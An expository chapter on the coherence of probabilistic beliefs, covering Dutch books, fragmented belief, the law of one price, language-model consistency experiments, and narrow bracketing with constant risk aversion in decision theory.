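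A proof that the given probabilities fit together can be short, because a joint distribution that fits *m* of them never needs more than *m* + 1 cases with a probability above zero. The hard part is finding those cases or showing that none exist. Suppose an outsider places bets that pairs of variables will move in opposite directions. To know whether the bets guarantee a profit, the outsider has to find the greatest number that can pay out at once. This is the same as dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups, which is a well-known hard problem. With three variables and a bet on each pair, it is easy to see that the answer is two. With hundreds of variables and a complicated pattern of links, there may be no practical way to find the answer.

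Acyclic patterns avoid this difficulty, because the firm only needs to compare models where they overlap. For other patterns, it can check small groups of claims. Dragonevskiy arranges such checks in a hierarchy by *k*, the largest number of claims that an outsider may combine in one set of bets. With *k* = 2, the checks cover a claim and its negation, or the same claim in two contexts. With *k* = 3, they include simple inferences, such as from two claims to their conjunction. In the theory of logical induction, the test of beliefs is also whether traders with limited computing power can exploit them.

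If *k* is fixed, the number of checks grows only as a power of the number of claims. One hundred claims have about 167,000 groups of up to three, and each group needs only a small calculation. But checking small groups can miss a conflict that involves more claims. Any two of the firm's three bets on opposite movement are coherent, so only a check with *k* = 3 finds the problem. With larger rings of pair models, even larger checks can miss a conflict. In the following rings, each model gives a probability of 0.9 that two neighbouring variables move in opposite directions.

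| Models in ring | Cost of a $1 bet on each pair | Most the bets can return | Guaranteed loss | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2.70 | $2 | $0.70 | 0.233 |
| 5 | $4.50 | $4 | $0.50 | 0.100 |
| 7 | $6.30 | $6 | $0.30 | 0.043 |
| 9 | $8.10 | $8 | $0.10 | 0.011 |
| 11 | $9.90 | $10 | none | 0 |

Removing any one model from a ring leaves a chain, which always fits a joint distribution, so a check that leaves out any part of the ring finds no conflict. In these examples, the conflicts that larger checks miss are also less serious, and with 11 models no conflict remains.

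Some missed conflicts are more serious. The firm that pays 10 cents for a bet on each of 100 suppliers passes every check of up to ten claims, because ten prices add up to exactly $1. The smallest groups that fail contain 11 claims, and there are more than 100 trillion groups of that size. But anyone who knows that the suppliers form a complete list can find the conflict by adding up the 100 prices. A large check can take little computation if the agent knows which claims to check together, since most of the computation goes into searching through all the possible groups.

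Fritz and Chaves study a different kind of limited check, which uses only the entropy H of each model, in bits. For three variables in a loop, every joint distribution satisfies

H(A, C) + H(B) ≤ H(A, B) + H(B, C).

Suppose A always matches B, and B always matches C, but A and C are unrelated. If each variable is equally likely to be up or down, the left side is 2 + 1 = 3 bits and the right side is 1 + 1 = 2, so no joint distribution exists. The same inequality applies however many values each variable can take. But the entropy is the same whether two such variables always match or always differ, so the test doesn't detect the conflict between the three coins. It also doesn't detect the conflict in the firm's models, where the left side is about 2.47 bits and the right side is 2.94.

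An agent can be coherent without checking its beliefs. Dragonevskiy therefore goes too far in concluding that, because full coherence is so hard to check, any agent with limited resources can be coherent only up to some level of the hierarchy. Jha and Nechita note that treating all the variables as independent always gives a valid joint distribution. A firm that priced its pair bets this way would be fully coherent with almost no computation, though it would ignore every connection between its variables. A firm with an acyclic set of models can keep many of those connections and still be coherent, provided that the models agree on the variables they share. The problem is hard for an agent that already has prices from a cyclic set of models and wants to know whether they fit together.

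## Consistency across contexts, in theory and in language models

An agent with several models may assign different probabilities to the same claim in two contexts. Whether this is a mistake depends on what changed between the contexts.

### When two prices for one claim conflict

Suppose again that the firm's purchasing model gives high demand a probability of 60% and its pricing model gives it 50%. An outsider who can bet against both at once gains 10 cents for each $1 bet. Now suppose that fuel is expensive in half of all weeks, and that the firm uses the purchasing model only in those weeks and the pricing model only in the others. If demand is high in 60% of the weeks when fuel is expensive and 50% of the rest, both probabilities are right. The context, here the price of fuel, is evidence about demand, and one joint distribution over the two gives both probabilities. An outsider cannot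 sell the firm a bet at 60 cents and count on buying it back at 50, because the firm uses only one model in any week.

Suppose the firm uses the purchasing model when a warehouse manager asks about demand and the pricing model when a sales manager asks. If who asks has no bearing on demand, the two probabilities conflict. The *law of one price* requires an agent to give a claim the same probability in every context that carries no evidence about that claim. The name comes from economics, where traders can profit when a good sells at different prices in two markets by buying it in one and selling it in the other. Dragonevskiy writes the law as *q*(φ; *c*) = *q*(φ; *c*′), where *q* is the probability the agent gives claim φ and the contexts *c* and *c*′ differ only in language, format or irrelevant detail.

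An agent that derived every price from one joint distribution that included the context as a variable would obey the law automatically. For other agents, someone has to judge which contexts carry evidence. For example, a stranger's offer to bet heavily against high demand may be evidence that demand will be low. A new wording may also change the claim, as when one manager uses "high demand" to mean sales above 1,000 units and the other uses it to mean sales above last year's.

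The problem is harder when one context contains information that the other lacks. Suppose the purchasing model has been given a reliable market report and the pricing model has not. The law allows them to give different probabilities, since the report is evidence. But an outsider who can choose which model to deal with can still sell at 60 cents and buy at 50. The same could happen to two employees who had not spoken to each other, even if neither had reasoned badly, and their employer would gain if they shared the report. It therefore matters whether separate contexts count as one believer or several, and philosophers have asked much the same question about people.

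### Beliefs held in fragments

In 1982 the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he had once held three beliefs that could not all be true: that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. His belief about the street's direction was in one fragment, his belief about the railway's direction was in another, and his belief that they were parallel was in both. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

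Lewis's fragments conflict in the same way as task models that disagree about a shared variable. One implies that the railway runs east–west and the other that it runs north–south. Someone who fully trusted whichever fragment they were using would pay almost $1 for a bet on "north–south" in one situation and sell it for almost nothing in the other. Neither situation gives evidence about the railway, so these prices violate the law of one price.

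In a review of the book *The Fragmented Mind*, Aronowitz (2023) defines fragmentation as the division of a belief state into parts that can represent the world in different and jointly incoherent ways. For example, a person may know in a conversation about biology that sea cucumbers are animals related to starfish, but not apply this knowledge when reading a menu.

Robert Stalnaker used fragmentation to address a problem with a standard model of belief, which represents a person's beliefs by the set of possible worlds compatible with them. In this model, a person believes everything that is true in all those worlds, including every logical consequence of their beliefs. Real people don't believe all these consequences. Under fragmentation, someone who holds "A" in one fragment and "if A then B" in another may fail to believe B until they combine the two. Stalnaker added that mathematical knowledge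 is knowledge about language, such as what a formula expresses. Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue that the strategy fails even if one grants this view of mathematics and any version of fragmentation short of an extreme one.

Other accounts connect fragments more directly to choices. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, recommends fragmented models for cases where a person can use information for some purposes but not others. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo give the example of someone who cannot think of an English word ending in "mt" but can say at once that "dreamt" is one. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, they represent a single state of mind as a family of probability functions, one for each condition of choice. The firm's agent has this structure by design, with one table of probabilities for each kind of decision.

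Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek treat beliefs as relative to questions. On Yalcin's account, a question divides the possibilities into its answers, and a person believes something only relative to a question that makes the necessary distinctions. Hoek adds that a belief guides action when the person's choice depends on the question it answers. He also requires that a person who believes an answer to a question also believe what that answer implies about any smaller question contained in the first. This rules out some conflicts between overlapping beliefs but not all. If Lewis had held his three beliefs as answers to three separate questions, none of the questions would have contained another. At 90 cents for a $1 bet on each belief, he would still have paid $2.70 for bets that could return at most $2.

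Fragmentation can benefit a limited mind. Egan argued in 2008 that human perception produces beliefs immediately but is not perfectly reliable. If a mind were fully unified, a mistaken glimpse would at once change every connected belief, whereas fragmentation lets older beliefs survive in other fragments and help correct the mistake.

Comparing fragments also takes effort. Elga and Rayo apply expected utility to the decision of what to attend to next, so a comparison is worthwhile only if its expected benefit outweighs the effort. Suppose comparing two models costs a firm $5 in staff time, and there is a one in ten chance that they conflict in a way that would cost the firm $30. The comparison saves $3 on average, so it is not worth making. If an outsider who finds the conflict can exploit it ten times, the average saving rises to $30 and the comparison becomes worthwhile. This argument can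 justify not looking for conflicts, but it does not justify keeping both beliefs after finding one.

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby objects that philosophers' talk of fragments does not usually refer to anything psychological. *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* presents a similar worry as a dilemma. If beliefs are dispositions to behave in certain ways, calling them fragmented only restates that the person behaves inconsistently. If beliefs are stored representations, the inconsistency is explained by which of them the person can access, and dividing them into fragments adds nothing.

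One possible empirical reply is that if human memory stores beliefs in separate groups, the fragments are real and help determine what a person can access. Another is to treat Elga and Rayo's family of probability functions as a record of what information is available for which choices. Such a record can be used to predict and evaluate decisions without explaining how the mind works. The objection is weak against the firm's agent, because its fragments are tables that an engineer can inspect. It is stronger against language models, because one network produces the answers in every context and evidence of fragmentation has to come mainly from behaviour.

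### Why the best predictor of text can have two prices

Language models are first trained to predict text, which rewards them for giving a high probability to the word that comes next. The best possible predictor matches the frequencies in the training text. Dragonevskiy proves that this predictor can violate the law of one price if the text comes from writers who disagree.

Suppose two writers each produce 500 texts about whether one river is longer than another. The first always says it is, and writes formally 80% of the time. The second always says it isn't, and writes formally 20% of the time.

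| | Texts that affirm the claim | Texts that deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 400 | 100 |
| Casual | 100 | 400 |

The best predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in formal text and 0.2 in casual text. An outsider can sell it a $1 bet on the claim for 80 cents in formal language and buy the bet back for 20 cents in casual language, making 60 cents whichever river is longer. In general, if each writer uses their usual style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, Bayes' rule gives prices of (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2. The outsider's profit is the difference, ρ, or ρ/2 per unit staked across the two bets. More text from the same writers would not change this profit.

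One objection is that the predictor is conditioning correctly, because style in these texts is good evidence about who is writing, and so about what the text will assert. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that people can question a deployed model in whatever language and format they choose, so their choice is no evidence about the river. He attributes the fault to a mismatch between training, which rewards imitation, and deployment, which requires advice.

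This reply seems right. "How would a text like this continue?" and "Is the claim true?" are different questions, and 0.8 is a correct answer only to the first. But Dragonevskiy goes too far in claiming that more data or larger models cannot close the gap, and that only an extra term in the training objective that compares contexts can. The predictor uses style because style is correlated with the answer in its training text. If later training asked the same questions in every style and rewarded the same answers in each, the best predictor would ignore style. Developers do train models beyond text prediction before deploying them, so the theorem alone does not establish that deployed models violate the law.

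Dragonevskiy reports his experiments in the same single-author preprint, which has had no external peer review. They cover only small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). He asked four models about 600 groups of related claims, on subjects such as capital cities, the heights of mountains and invented objects, and took their prices from the probability of the first word of the answer. His planned measure was the median exploitability within one question format. He had decided in advance to consider the problem negligible if the median was below 0.05 for every model, and it was. He then compared the prices of the same claim in a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question.

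| Model | Median exploitability within a format | Mean guaranteed profit across formats | Claims with a profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

The profits are per unit staked, so 0.15 means that the two prices for a $1 bet differed by about 30 cents on average. The pattern fits the theorem, but it is weaker evidence than a planned test because Dragonevskiy chose this comparison after seeing the data. The pattern could also arise because a small model is worse at one of the two languages.

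The largest Qwen model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals and people's ages, but the median profit from pairs of bets was 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers, close to the maximum of 0.5. The model was also extremely confident, giving most claims a probability near 0 or 1. This makes its low exploitability within a format less impressive, because a model that gives a false claim a probability of 1 and its negation 0 is still coherent. When a model this confident changes its answer between formats, its price can move by almost a dollar.

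### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy next tried to remove the incoherence through training. A simulated trader searches for pairs of bets that guarantee a profit, and training penalizes the model in proportion to that profit. If the model's prices for a claim and its negation are *p* and *p*′, the best pair of bets earns |*p* + *p*′ − 1|/2 per unit staked. If *p* and *p*′ are instead its prices for the same claim in two formats, the best pair earns |*p* − *p*′|/2.

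In the first experiment, the smallest Qwen model was trained on true and false statements, with or without the trader. The trader reduced the median profit on negations from 0.33 to 0.003, but two of the four runs collapsed. A collapsed model either gave every claim a probability of about 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but no longer tracked the truth. Neither form of collapse leaves the trader any guaranteed profit.

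The second experiment therefore added an *anchor*, a penalty applied to claims whose truth was known. The penalty was the squared difference between the model's price and the correct answer (0 or 1). The experiment also gave the trader less weight. A later experiment used the anchor without the trader to separate their effects.

| Training | Median profit on negations | Mean profit across formats |
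|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and anchor | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, anchor and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

With all three parts, eight of ten runs met the stability standard, and accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% for training on facts only. The anchor explained part of the improvement on negations, but only the trader reduced the profit across formats. In theory, rewarding correct answers in every format should eventually make the format irrelevant, but it did not in these short runs.

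Some of the effect carried over to new material. Phi-3.5, a model from another family, improved in a similar way and remained much more coherent than its control when questions used a phrase for negation that it had not seen in training. A trader that had to learn which bets were genuine and which were false worked about as well as one that was given this information. Results were less stable at 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs collapsed. Four more runs with a weaker trader or a stronger anchor did not collapse, but that is too few to establish a reliable method.

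Dragonevskiy also compared training with moving the untrained model's prices to the nearest coherent ones. Moving the prices raised accuracy on pairs of negations from 53% to 61% but lowered it on pairs of paraphrases from 50% to 47%. This repair always reduces the squared error of a set of prices, but it need not increase the number of claims on the correct side of 50%.

### Forecasts by larger models

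Researchers mostly test larger models on forecasts, because they can check whether forecasts are consistent with each other before anyone knows the outcomes. Zhu and Griffiths reported in 2024 that language models' probability judgements were incoherent, though they tested only simple settings with two events.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten checks to models including GPT-4o and o1-mini, asking each question separately. They counted an inconsistency as a violation if it was at least as serious as giving a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. On questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini violated the negation check 58% of the time. It violated the paraphrase check, which tests whether a reworded question gets the same probability, 56% of the time. More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately,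 perhaps because better models do better at both.

Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that asks a model a logically related question and adjusts the two answers until they are consistent. Its forecasts became more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. The method can leave a conflict even on a check it uses. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6 and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. Adjusting each answer against the next gives the claim about 0.55 and its paraphrase about 0.65, so they still differ by 0.1.

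A more complete test looks for the best combination of bets on a whole set of forecasts. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave fifteen models 60 days of returns for a stock and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. Excluding the impossible event and the certain one, these ranges can form 14 events, and they asked about each in a separate session. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave the combined range 0.8167. Buying a third of a $1 bet on each range and selling a third of a $1 bet on the combined range guarantees a profit of about 1.1 cents.

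Across fifteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, average profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent ones were usually more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model. Irrelevant notes from the user could increase the profit about tenfold. The most harmful included an uninformed guess that the probability was around 70% and a remark that the user felt optimistic. A remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% also did significant harm. Such notes can make forecasts incoherent if they shift the probabilities of a claim and its negation in the same direction. Adding a relevant news headline about the company also made the forecasts less coherent.

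Averaging up to five answers to each question reduced the incoherence only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time. Most of the incoherence was therefore systematic. But it almost disappeared when the researchers put all 14 questions in one query.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference between separate and shared contexts. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models, Gemma 4 and the older Qwen 2.5, on 30 sets of questions about future events, with ten sets for each of three rules: the probabilities of a complete list of outcomes must sum to 1, a claim cannot be more probable than one it implies, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When each question had its own chat, the models violated the rules in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When the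 questions in a set shared one chat, Gemini violated the rules in 10% of the sets and Gemma in one set.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting representation shared across separate chats. This is plausible, though a shared chat may also help more superficially. A model that has already answered 0.6 can subtract this from 1 when asked about the negation, whether or not 0.6 reflects a stable belief. Either way, an agent that answers related questions in separate sessions loses most of the coherence its model is capable of. Kotawala's four specialists, whose probabilities summed to 2.50, had this problem.

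Coherence within a chat also depends on how the model works out its answer. Filbry and colleagues gave models the exact probabilities for an invented classification problem, then supplied experimental results one at a time. Models that had to answer without reasoning soon strayed far from the correct probabilities. With reasoning, recent models were close to exact when the problem had a formula. In a harder version without one, Gemini reported the output of simulations it had not run, but came close to the right answer when it could run code. (A model whose predictions do not match those it expects to make after new evidence is open to a different kind of sure loss, as Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, explain.)

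### From stated probabilities to choices

A model may state coherent probabilities and then choose as if it believed something else. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using simplified medical diagnosis tasks. They ask a model for both a probability and a decision, then check whether a nearly rational decision-maker with that probability could have made the decision. The test requires no assumption about what the model values. For example, if the model gives two patients the same probability of disease but consistently treats the one who turns out to be ill, its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities omit. Yamin and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities omit some of the information in their decisions, but that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models.

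The best evidence that capable models act on consistent beliefs comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. They then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers. For the most capable models, a number inferred from the probability answers predicted the decisions well, and vice versa. These predictions typically explained 60% to 90% of the variation, but they were much less accurate for weaker models.

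This result does not rule out some exploitable differences between contexts. In the main analysis, the researchers estimate a separate threshold for action for each decision prompt. If a model's threshold were always a belief of 40% under one wording and 60% under another, a single number could predict its decisions perfectly, but an outsider could profit from the difference.

Smolin and Wilder also ran a stricter test, using three equivalent ways to describe a decision. A model can be told that it should act if the probability exceeds one third, that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it can bet at odds of 2 to 1. They fitted their formula to decisions under two of these descriptions and used it to predict decisions under the third. The formula explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation for the most capable models. This suggests that wording has a limited effect on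 these models, but it does not rule out a sure loss.

They also examined whether separate conversations count as one believer. They let a model reason about a case for a while, continued from that point several times, and compared the resulting beliefs. Beliefs changed meaningfully during reasoning, so it can be useful to attribute them to a particular conversation instead of the whole model. Two conversations that disagree are then like the two employees who have not spoken, and the firm that relies on both still bears the loss.

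*Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) proposes a related test for simulated people. It surveys an agent on its preference about a topic and its openness to persuasion, then checks whether the agent's conversations with others fit those answers. The survey answers and the conversations can each look realistic even if they contradict one another.

Choices can also depend on how a menu presents the options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk, answering immediately with a single letter. The models ranked the investments with almost no cycles and rejected those that were worse in both respects. But moving an option within the menu, or adding a third option that was clearly worse than another, could change how strongly a model preferred an option. These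 shifts changed the choice itself only when the model was nearly indifferent.

All twelve models were risk-averse, but their degree of risk aversion varied enough between developers to produce different portfolios from the same menu. A firm that used one developer's model for purchasing and another's for hedging could therefore have two attitudes to risk without having chosen either. Buchanan and Foster found that further training could bring an open model's attitude to risk close to a chosen target, so a firm could in principle give all its models the same attitude.

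## Choices that are each sensible and jointly dominated

A firm can waste money even when all its models use the same probabilities and the same attitude to risk. Each decision may be reasonable given what its model covers, and the waste is visible only when the decisions are considered together.

### Inconsistent exchange rates

Choices that are each sensible can be jointly dominated even without any uncertainty. Suppose a firm pays $40 in one task to save an hour of a driver's time, and in another task refuses to pay $15 to save the same driver an hour. The first decision makes sense by itself if an hour is worth more than $40, and the second if an hour is worth less than $15. If the firm reversed both decisions, it would still save one hour but would spend $15 instead of $40, so its actual combination is dominated whatever an hour is worth.

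The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument about a hospital that divides its budget among many treatments. If the hospital pays more to save a life in one department than it refuses to pay in another, moving money from the first to the second would save more lives for the same total spending. If the hospital can move money in small amounts and no such move would save more lives, it must be acting as if it put a single price on a life, even if its managers would never state one.

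A single price is also enough to prevent this kind of waste. Suppose the agent accepts a time saving in any task exactly when it costs less than $30 an hour. Each decision then maximises $30 times the hours saved, minus the cost. Hours and dollars add up across tasks, so together the decisions maximise the same quantity for the whole firm. No other combination of choices can save as much time for less money, because it would score higher. Shared prices are therefore a natural remedy for an agent with separate models.

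A fixed price may still be wrong for the agent. For example, a worker might require at least $2 for the first 15 tasks of the day and at least $3 for the next 15, when she is tired. She receives two separate offers of $2.40 for 15 tasks. If she considers each offer on its own, she accepts both and earns $4.80 for effort that she values at $5. Accepting only one would have left her 40 cents ahead. She has done badly by her own standards, although the combination she chose is not dominated, because she earned more money by working more.

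Economists call her mistake *narrow bracketing*, making each choice as if the agent's other choices did not exist. (Some philosophers use "bracketing" differently, for setting aside consequences that nobody can predict.) A *broad* bracketer chooses among combinations. *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices* (Fallucchi and Kaufmann, 2021) proves that narrow and broad bracketers always choose alike only if money values add, meaning two bundles together are worth the sum of their separate values. If the agent can receive any amount of a good in any task, each unit must always be worth the same. The condition is weaker when tasks have less in common. If one task involves work and money and another involves food and money, only the value of money has to be constant per unit. The value of work can depend on the amount in any way, because all the work is in one task.

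Their experiment tested whether people bracket narrowly even when bracketing broadly is easy. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, decoded sequences of letters into numbers. Some chose between 15 sequences for a total of $6 and 30 sequences for a higher total. Others had to do 15 sequences and would receive $2 for completing the study. They chose between doing no more sequences for an extra $4 and doing 15 more for a larger extra payment. The two groups faced the same possible totals. In one scenario, the group that saw totals wanted an average of $2.88 for the additional 15 sequences, while the group that saw extras wanted only $2.07. A third group, which saw the same extras but had no required sequences, wanted $2.31. Having to do 15 sequences first should have made extra work less attractive, but it did not.

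Across the scenarios, the wording changed the average wage that workers wanted by 13% to 28%. A worker with both valuations would take on 15 sequences for $2.10 when an offer mentioned extras, then give up $2.80 to avoid them when it mentioned totals. The groups contained different people, so the experiment supports this only for averages. Fallucchi and Kaufmann also tried to draw attention to the required work by telling workers that the extra sequences would come after it. The average wage that workers wanted rose from $2.70 to $2.96 in one scenario, but the statistical evidence for an effect was weak.

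### A pair of gambles

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example of narrow bracketing, which involves risk. *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) uses a version with smaller amounts. Participants see two decisions on the same page and know that both will count towards their payment.

- *Decision 1:* A, a sure gain of £2.40, or B, a 25% chance to gain £10.
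- *Decision 2:* C, a sure loss of £7.50, or D, a 75% chance to lose £10.

Many people choose A and D. They are cautious about gains, so they prefer the sure £2.40 from A even though B is worth £2.50 on average. They would rather gamble than accept a certain loss, so they prefer D to C. The totals are as follows.

| | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain £2.40 | lose £7.60 |
| B and C | gain £2.50 | lose £7.50 |

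B and C together offer the same gamble as A and D, with 10 pence added to every total, so everyone who prefers more money to less should prefer them. The dominance concerns the chances of each total, so B and C can still turn out worse. The outcomes of B and D are independent, and in 19% of cases B would pay nothing and D would cost nothing, leaving the person who chose A and D with more money. This person has accepted a worse set of chances, but not a guaranteed loss as in a Dutch book.

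| Experiment | Stakes | Share choosing A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | Small, real | 60% |
| Tversky and Kahneman | Large, hypothetical | 73% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory | Small, real | 28% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory | Small, hypothetical | 34% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory and US survey | Large, hypothetical | about 60% |

The replication found the same pattern, though it was much less common when the money was real. Rabin and Weizsäcker then offered the four combinations as a single choice. Nobody in the laboratory chose A and D, and only 6% of the survey's respondents did. This is good evidence that people chose the dominated combination because they considered the decisions separately, not because they wanted its consequences. In another example, displaying the combinations reduced dominated choices only from 50% to 29%, and Rabin and Weizsäcker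 say they cannot explain why it helped less.

A narrow bracketer may avoid the dominated pair by luck, for instance by cautiously choosing A and C. The share of people who bracket narrowly can therefore be larger than the share who choose A and D. Using all the decisions in their study, Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that 89% of people bracket narrowly. This estimate depends on the strong assumption that people have the same tastes and differ only in how they bracket. Ellis and Freeman designed a test that classifies each person individually, in a study first released in 2020 and published in 2024. Zhang (2021) reports in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk* that the 2020 version found most participants were best described as either fully narrow or fully broad, with only about 5% in between.

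### Why caution has to be constant

Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that an agent can choose a dominated pair even if it is cautious about everything, rather than cautious about gains and willing to gamble on losses. Their theorem uses two quantities. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent considers equally good. The *risk premium* is the gamble's average payoff minus its certainty equivalent, which is how much the agent would pay to avoid the risk.

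Suppose that adding a fixed amount to every payoff of some gamble changes an agent's risk premium by more than δ. According to the theorem, if the agent brackets narrowly, there are two independent decisions, each with two options, in which it chooses a combination that another combination beats by δ. The only assumptions are that the agent can compare any two gambles, prefers more money to less and has a certainty equivalent for every gamble.

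For example, suppose an agent values each payoff at its square root, a standard way to represent caution. An even chance of $0 or $100 averages 5 on this scale, the same as a sure $25. The average payoff is $50, so the risk premium is $25. Adding $300 to both payoffs gives an even chance of $300 or $400, which is worth about $348.20 to the agent, so the risk premium falls to about $1.80. The agent faces one decision about each gamble.

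| | Choice | Rejected option |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | $26 for certain | $0 or $100 |
| Task 2 | $300 or $400 | $348 for certain |
| Total | $326 or $426 | $348 or $448 |

The agent would have been $22 better off with the two options it rejected. It paid a high price to avoid risk in the first task and kept the same amount of risk in the second, where avoiding it would have been cheap. Swapping the choices in this way leaves the agent better off whenever the risk premium differs between two versions of a gamble, even if both tasks use the same utility function, as they do here.

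The loss can be large. For agents that maximise expected utility, Rabin and Weizsäcker relate the size of this loss to the distance between the agent's utility function and the nearest one with a constant risk premium. For most of the utility functions that economists use, this distance grows without limit as the range of payoffs widens. They also consider an agent that maximises a weighted average of the utility of its total income and the sum of the utilities from each task. Unless its risk premium is constant, this agent can choose dominated combinations however small a weight it puts on the separate tasks.

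The exception is *constant absolute risk aversion*, where adding a fixed amount to every payoff never changes the risk premium. An agent of this kind that maximises expected utility and is averse to risk has the utility function

*u*(*w*) = −exp(−*aw*),

where *w* is money and *a* is a positive number that measures caution. Let *X* be the payoff from one task and *Y* the payoff from another. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

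E[*u*(*X* + *Y*)] = −E[exp(−*aX*)] × E[exp(−*aY*)].

Both factors on the right are positive, so the agent maximizes expected utility by making each factor as small as possible. It can do this one task at a time, because the best option in each task does not depend on what it does in the other. Choosing separately therefore gives the highest expected utility, and if the agent prefers more money, the combined choice can't be dominated. Certainty equivalents of independent gambles also add up. With *a* = 0.01 per dollar, an even chance of $0 or $100 is worth $38, an even chance of $300 or $400 is worth $338, and the two together are worth $376.

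### Every task needs the same measure of value

Constant caution does not prevent jointly dominated choices if the level of caution differs between tasks. Suppose the firm's hedging model uses *a* = 0.01 and its purchasing model uses *a* = 0.005. An even chance of $0 or $100 is then worth about $38 in hedging and $44 in purchasing. The firm will take a sure $39 over the gamble in hedging, and an independent copy of the gamble over a sure $43 in purchasing. Reversing both choices would leave it with the same risk and $4 more.

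*Monotone additive statistics* (Mu et al., 2021) shows when separate choices can be combined without being dominated. A *statistic* here is a rule that assigns a number to every gamble. It is *monotone* if a better set of chances never gets a lower number, and *additive* if the number for the sum of two independent gambles is the sum of their numbers. Suppose two agents rank gambles separately, or one agent does so for two tasks. Given two technical conditions, the combined choices are never dominated if and only if both rankings use the same monotone additive statistic.

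Such a statistic is safe because if the chosen gamble gets a higher number than the rejected one in each task, the chosen total also gets a higher number than the rejected total, which would be impossible if the chosen total were dominated. The certainty equivalent under constant absolute risk aversion is one such statistic. Another is the average of two of these certainty equivalents with different values of *a*. No single exponential utility function can reproduce that average, so the safe class includes somewhat more than the exponential formula.

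It excludes some rules whose risk premium is constant. The risk-weighted rule discussed earlier, which multiplies each possible improvement by the square of its probability, is an example if it values money itself at face value. Adding $300 to every payoff raises a gamble's value by exactly $300. But an even chance of $0 or $100 is worth $25 by this rule, and the sum of two independent copies is worth $62.50 instead of $50. The rule is not additive, and one can construct a dominated pair from the difference:

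- *Task 1.* The agent can have the sum of two independent gambles on $0 or $100, worth $62.50, or one such gamble plus $37, worth $62. It takes the sum.
- *Task 2.* The agent can have $26 for certain or one such gamble, worth $25. It takes the $26.

It ends up with two gambles and $26. The options it rejected would have left it with two gambles and $37, so it has given up $11. An agent with this attitude to risk cannot safely decide its tasks separately, even if they are unrelated.

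### When the tasks depend on the same events

The exponential derivation depends on the tasks being independent, and a firm's tasks rarely are. For example, its purchasing costs and its hedging contracts both depend on the price of fuel. In the earlier fuel example, a cautious agent took a sure $40 twice instead of two opposite bets that together always pay $100. Constant caution does not prevent this, because with *a* = 0.01 the agent values each bet at $38 and still prefers the $40 both times.

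Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, study agents that divide their sources of income into *brackets*. Such an agent evaluates the total income within each bracket correctly, including any correlations, then adds up the certainty equivalents of the brackets. Narrow bracketing puts every source in its own bracket, but an agent could also use a few large ones. They prove that if the sources may be correlated, the agent respects dominance only if it is equivalent to an agent with a single bracket that maximises the expected utility of its total income. If all the sources are independent, an agent with separate brackets also respects dominance as long as the brackets share the same constant absolute risk aversion.

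An agent with several brackets avoids dominated choices across a group of income sources exactly when one bracket contains the whole group. If the firm evaluated purchasing and hedging together but left pricing separate, it could still choose a dominated combination of hedging and pricing decisions. Risk neutrality is the only risk attitude that rules out dominated combinations under fully separate decisions for every possible correlation between income sources. A risk-neutral agent makes the same choices however its income is divided into brackets, so the rule about brackets applies to the largest ones that fit an agent's choices.

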